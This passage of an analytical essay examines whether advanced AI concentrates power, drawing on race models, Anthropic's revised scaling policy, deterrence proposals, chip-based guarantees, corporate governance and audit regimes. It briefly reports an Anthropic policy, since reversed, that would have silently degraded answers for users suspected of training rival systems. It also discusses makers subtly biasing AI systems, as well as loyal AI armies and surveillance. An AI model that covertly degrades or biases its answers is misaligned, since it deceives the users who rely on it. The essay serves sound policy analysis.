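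People also have to believe what investigators find. Fears about misinformation are often exaggerated. Qureshi cited a study, co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, that found most people still got their news from mainstream sources and were harder to mislead than many assumed. Hadshar replied that people may in future learn about the world mostly through AI systems, which their makers could subtly bias. She also acknowledged that AI's effect on public understanding could be good.

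The oil-funded ruler described earlier restrained himself only if abuse led to removal at least about 40 percent of the time. If AI exposed every abuse, courts would still have to act successfully on at least about 40 percent of them. A ruler whose police were loyal machines might ignore four rulings out of five, which would leave the chance of removal too low to restrain him even with every abuse exposed.

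AI would also help a ruler learn what people think and plan. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a dictator who has to guess what people think, because frightened people cheer whether or not they support him. If AI let him search everyone's private messages, he would no longer have to judge his support by the cheering. He might also identify the organisers of a protest before they had found each other. Davidson and colleagues expect loyal AI in government to make it easier to watch people and target opponents, even without any military use.

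### Will power become concentrated at all?

Parts of the AI industry are already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The researchers expected rising costs, faster progress and perhaps government takeovers to reduce the number of leading developers further.

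Not all the trends Davidson and colleagues cite point toward concentration. The cost of developing a leading model was growing about 2.5 times a year, but the computing needed to reach any given level of performance was falling by about two-thirds each year. Matching a model that needed a billion dollars' worth of computing would take about 110 million dollars' worth two years later, if computing prices stayed the same. Smaller developers could therefore often match the leaders a year or two late. One dataset lists four developers of the most expensive models from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since. Theft of models could spread the technology further, as could rising profits that attract new companies. Davidson and colleagues consider these reasons weaker than the ones for concentration, but that is a judgement about which trends will last.

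How much it helps to get an AI model late depends on what people want it for. An auditor can look for fraud in a town's accounts with a two-year-old model, but a defender whose opponent has much better hacking tools may get little use from one.

Expert forecasts give little guidance on timing. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers that estimated a 50 percent chance of AI being able to do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50 percent chance of AI automating all human occupations by 2116. Those dates are almost seventy years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. AI has also advanced a great deal since the survey.

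Hadshar's article also lists ways in which power might stay distributed. Automated research might speed up progress less than expected, so laggards could catch up. Competition might keep good models available to consumers, and AI might make it easier for citizens to state their preferences directly. Existing institutions could then have enough time to adapt.

Another objection is political. Almost nobody would gain from a world run by a handful of people, and the losers would include many who are rich and powerful now. Hadshar accepts that this is a reason for hope, but she doubts that people would act in time. Change might come too quickly, information might be poor, and other crises might distract them. Some of the wealthy might also give up influence in exchange for a great deal of money. These possibilities make successful resistance uncertain, but they don't show that it would fail.

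The dispute about how many companies will lead matters more for some dangers than for others. Hadshar thinks a company could secretly build a robot army only if it were far ahead of everyone else. A head of state could make the national army personally loyal to him without any company having such a lead. He could buy equally good systems from several competing companies, as long as none of them refused to sell on those terms.

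## Would making AI-empowered actors more secure reduce abuse?

Most proposals for advanced AI would make someone secure against one particular threat. A long lead would protect a careful developer from faster rivals, a treaty would protect one state from another, and special shares protect a company's founder from other shareholders. To judge such a proposal, we need to know whom it protects against, whether the protected party must behave well to stay secure, and whether anyone could later remove the protection.

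### A safe lead for a careful developer

A developer who is far ahead can slow down when its systems become dangerous and still keep its lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much caution a given lead allows.

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between them. If e is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

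Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It therefore holds back as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can take precautions up to that level without losing the race.

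| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

Halving the enmity makes the race as safe as doubling the lead would. Losing would presumably bother a rival less if it expected the winner to share the benefits and leave it alone. So a leader who could credibly promise this would need a smaller lead for the race to be equally safe. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

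The model covers accidents but not how a successful winner treats the public. Suppose a close race has a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and the winner then faces enough rivals and regulators for the result to be worth 0.8 to the public. If disaster is worth zero, the race is worth 0.24 on average. If a long lead raises the chance of avoiding disaster to 90 percent but leaves the winner unchecked, the public is better off only if life under that winner is worth more than about 0.27, or a third of its value under a winner who faces checks.

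#### Does being ahead make people careful?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea on paired volunteers. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

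The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, or that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. In later exploratory analyses of 338 players, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had done so. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut those odds by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

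However, the estimates imply that players who had just chosen Unsafe did not take fewer risks as they got further ahead. Winners had also chosen Unsafe more often, on average, than losers. If AI development works the same way, a lead would make a careful developer more careful, but careful developers would be less likely to get the lead.

#### A pause that depends on a lead

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to have an unusually firm policy on pausing. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant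 lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the plans it will carry out whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it promises to follow only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

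Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the policy change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had always let Anthropic revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A critic replied in a comment that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start, and called the change massive.

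Under the new condition, Anthropic does not have to pause when the race is close, which is when the chance of disaster is highest in the 2013 model. Anthropic also decides whether its own lead is significant, and it can rewrite the policy, as it did four more times between February and July 2026. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals could use the same argument, and several might believe this at once.

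*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate what a pause by one company would achieve. The paper simulates three equal labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent.

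The gap arises because each lab undervalues delay. Waiting another month reduces a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent through the delay itself and by another 2.5 percent through worse odds of commercial leadership. The lab also considers only the danger from its own research, which is a third of the total. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if that reduces the industry's total hazard by about 8.3 percent, or three times 2.75. Labs acting together would accept the same delay for a 0.25 percent reduction.

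In Gan's model, if one lab alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. The lab that slowed down would also gain by speeding up again, so its pledge would not hold. This supports Anthropic's view that unilateral restraint is hard to sustain, but not the view that such restraint makes the world less safe, because the chance of catastrophe falls in the model even when no other lab makes a pledge. However, the labs in the model all spend the same share of their computing power on safety, whereas Anthropic's argument requires the company to be more careful than the labs that would overtake it.

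These figures describe a scenario. The 75 percent comes from an AI Futures Project forecast, and Gan chose other values to fit it. When he starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers the danger to about 4 percent.

#### Restraint without a lead

In the 2013 model, teams cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. In one equilibrium, which they call pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower races until it catches up with the leader.

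Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year when both develop at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. If racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than 5 percent a year, the firms do better by slowing to the pace of safety research than by racing forever. But a firm that pulls ahead alone gains more than one that advances beside its rival, so firms may race even when both would prefer not to. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At low levels, restraint cannot last.

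The leader in this equilibrium pauses only until it loses its lead or safety catches up, but firms that are level can also restrain each other. Neither needs a secure lead for this, but each needs to know what the other is doing. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that when firms doubt one another's rationality enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

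### Guarantees between states

States have similar worries and more ways to act on them. A government that fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Racing would also encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Any state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect the others to sabotage the project, perhaps first by hacking and in the last resort by attacking its data centres. Under MAIM, a state's AI programme would therefore be secure on the condition that it did not look like a bid for dominance.

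The weakness is that rivals have to judge from outside whether the condition holds for a secret project. If a state runs 20 large projects, none of them a bid for dominance, and its rival has a 5 percent chance of wrongly attacking each one, the chance of at least one unjustified attack is about 64 percent. MAIM also protects only other states, because rivals would have no reason to sabotage the AI projects of a government that used AI to control its own citizens without threatening anyone abroad.

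#### Rules inside the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states could check one another through AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could confirm, for example, that a model used less than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block forbidden work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could disable itself permanently.

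Such devices don't yet exist in a form that rival states would trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how inspectors might guard the factories, partly by testing one in every thousand devices at random. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this test would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. Testing three in every thousand would raise the chance to about 95 percent. But a single altered device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and even the larger sample would have only a 0.3 percent chance of catching it. Sampling therefore works better against secret large-scale training than against theft.

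States could use the chips to give one another two kinds of guarantee. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, they would keep any state from getting too far ahead, for instance by capping the size of models, sharing access to the best ones or letting each bloc veto the others' largest projects. Under a sovereignty guarantee, a state could take the lead but would promise not to build anything that threatened other states' survival, such as technology that defeats their nuclear deterrents.

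Leading states would prefer to give sovereignty guarantees, because they could keep most of the benefits of AI. Lagging states have reason to refuse, since nobody can list in advance every technology that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, and by the time a new one appeared they would be too weak to bargain. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to push for a balance of power while they still have military and economic leverage.

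A veto could work through expiring licences. Each bloc's chips would need a licence from the other bloc to run, and either bloc could refuse to renew it if the other raced ahead. Aarne and Petrie see this as a gentler version of MAIM that would give weaker states bargaining power without bombing. A mistaken veto would also be much easier to reverse than a mistaken air strike.

#### Who can change the rules?

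States could use the hardware only to check compliance. Any state could then walk away at any time, and the others would respond in kind. Or they could build the rules into the chips and require several states to sign any change. A state acting alone could then drop the rules only by slowly producing new chips without them, which would give the others time to react. This makes each state's promise to follow the rules more believable, but it also makes a bad rule harder to remove.

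Suppose five states decide on changes to the rules. Each independently approves good changes 90 percent of the time and harmful ones 20 percent of the time.

| Approvals needed | Good changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates harmful changes, but it also blocks two in five good changes, including corrections to earlier mistakes. If the five governments share an interest, they won't judge independently, and they might all approve a rule that helped them against their own citizens.

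Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country's army consists mostly of AI systems, whoever controls those systems controls the country. Hardware guarantees could help keep such an army under civilian, democratic command. But the government would have to install guarantees that restrain itself, and foreign states have less reason to insist on these than on limits to the army's strength. The proposals for states are therefore better at making governments secure against one another than at making them answer to the people they rule.

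### Control inside companies

OpenAI tried to make its chief executive easy to remove by putting the company under a non-profit whose directors did not answer to shareholders. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI that had offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

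The board had a legal right to remove him but could not run the company without its staff. It gave the staff little explanation, so they could not judge whether he deserved to be removed. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required them to dismiss him. Many employees owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed, so their loyalty to him is weak evidence about his conduct.

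People who can refuse to work usually limit a leader's power, but in this case they protected him. If AI did their work, a board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing that everyone would leave. But the chief executive would no longer need the staff either. The outcome might then depend on who controlled the computers and passwords, and on whether a court could enforce an order in time.

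Anthropic publicly described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of the directors, and eventually a majority. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Investors who want faster growth therefore can't simply vote in a more obliging board. This makes management more secure against those investors but less secure against the trustees.

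A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. This would be a remedy if trustees abused their position, but shareholders could also use it to remove trustees who insisted on an expensive pause. The trustees' power has also never faced a test like the one at OpenAI, when staff and investors were ready to leave.

#### Founders who cannot lose a vote

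When a company sells shares to the public, its founders can keep shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs to own just over 9 percent of the company to hold a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of this kind, which give him a much larger percentage of the votes than of the company.

AI developers face this choice when they go public. A founder who controls the votes can accept a year of lower profits to test a model properly, and shareholders can't dismiss him for it. He resembles Olson's secure ruler, who can plan ahead. But his security against shareholders is nearly unconditional, so they can't dismiss him for misusing the company's AI either, and the public has to hope that he is careful. Courts and regulators can still punish him, and some companies limit the risk with a "sunset"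 clause that turns shares with extra votes into ordinary ones after a set number of years. The founder keeps control until then, however, and if AI develops quickly, those early years may matter most.

To address this danger, Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI can do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even insiders with the most access could not use it to cause catastrophe. This will probably require controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's rules on use. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for insider threats. But the controls on the chief executive are among the recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally. A company's own monitoring can restrain its chief executive only if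 the staff or systems responsible for it report to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

### Outside checks

An AI company can escape much of its own oversight by choosing its overseers, so outsiders have to be able to examine it too. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits and sets no limit on speed.

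In Gan's model, the accord leaves the race almost unchanged. If the audits persuaded every lab to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would also raise their capability spending from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, whereas it would fall to 4 percent if they spent the same amount on safety under a common rule. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work, but it gives a good reason to doubt that they would slow the labs down.

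The accord may do even less about abuse of power. Its checks cover what the models can do and whether they behave as developers intended. A chief executive who used a well-behaved model to gather damaging information about his critics might pass all of them. A founder who controls a company's votes also chooses the directors on the independent committee.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see more than auditors who visit. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and that Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. The evaluators' usefulness depends partly on their security. An evaluator whom the company pays and can remove has a reason to please it. She needs protection like a judge's, with an outside body that appoints her and decides whether she has done her job badly. It would then be harder for the companies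 to withdraw their pledges when an evaluator found something embarrassing.

#### Could inspection speed up the race?

In the 2013 model, more information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and capabilities range from 0 to 2, so dropping every precaution helps a team as much as a capability gain of 1. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, and if each knows both, it is 42 percent. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety.

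Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy makes restraint harder seems to contradict this, but the firms in their model can respond to what they see. Information about a rival's progress is useful to a firm that can slow down when the rival does. In a single race with no chance to respond, it mainly shows how much risk a firm must take to win. So evaluators' reports would help most if companies had already agreed on how to respond to them. Without such an agreement, evaluators could publish how careful each company is and keep its exact capabilities confidential, though that would make it harder to tell whether a company was secretly ahead.

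#### Laws with penalties

Audits required by law, as in Illinois, don't depend on companies volunteering. The European Union's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

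A fine of three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' sales. If skipping a safety test let a company release a model a month earlier and take many customers from its rivals, it might willingly pay the fine. Losing the European market would cost much more, but that threat has limited force against a company that keeps its best model for its own use, and an executive planning to seize power would have little reason to sell the model he was using.

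### Few hands or many?

Race models provide the best case for concentrating AI development. In Gan's model, the danger rises with the number of labs.

| Labs racing | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding teams also usually increases the danger in the 2013 model. One exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

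*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that an industry has fixed resources, which fragmentation shifts from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public developer entering the race. A simpler argument concerns misuse. A company can monitor how people use a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread widely.

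Competition can also make firms deploy too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may hold back and let its rivals find out whether a new system is safe. A merger might then speed up deployment. But all these models measure accidents or profits, not what the last remaining developer would do to people who could no longer go elsewhere.

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay on Andy Konwinski's website, takes up that problem. It describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its product's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. The essay objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make, however good its intentions. It argues that researchers find mistakes by challenging one another openly, and calls for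 a well-funded public research commons where scientists could work on advanced AI without joining a private company.

Gan's argument for openness is that if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, because each lab's research would advance them all. The labs would then slow to the coordinated pace without any rule. He calls this an ideal form of open source, and real releases fall well short of it. Companies publish late, keep some findings private, and can't stop foreign rivals from using what they publish. Open publication would also give dangerous abilities to people who want to misuse them, which his model leaves out.

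Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want to divide power among people, states, companies and AI systems, as a federal constitution divides it among governments. They acknowledge that this relies on the institutions of liberal democracies. Their proposal offers little to people whose ruler controls both the state and the companies.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The race models are about how many projects compete, whereas critics of concentration worry about how few people control each project. A society could have one large project that many people are able to stop. For example, several states could run it together, publish the reasons for major decisions, and use outside evaluators whom its director could not dismiss. That would remove the race between those states without making the director secure against everyone.

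Members of such a project would have to trust one another enough to join while remaining wary enough to monitor one another. The project would also be an attractive target, because any group that captured it would face no competitor of similar strength, whereas a group that captured one of five companies would still have four rivals. The vetoes would have to work even if someone tried to ignore them.
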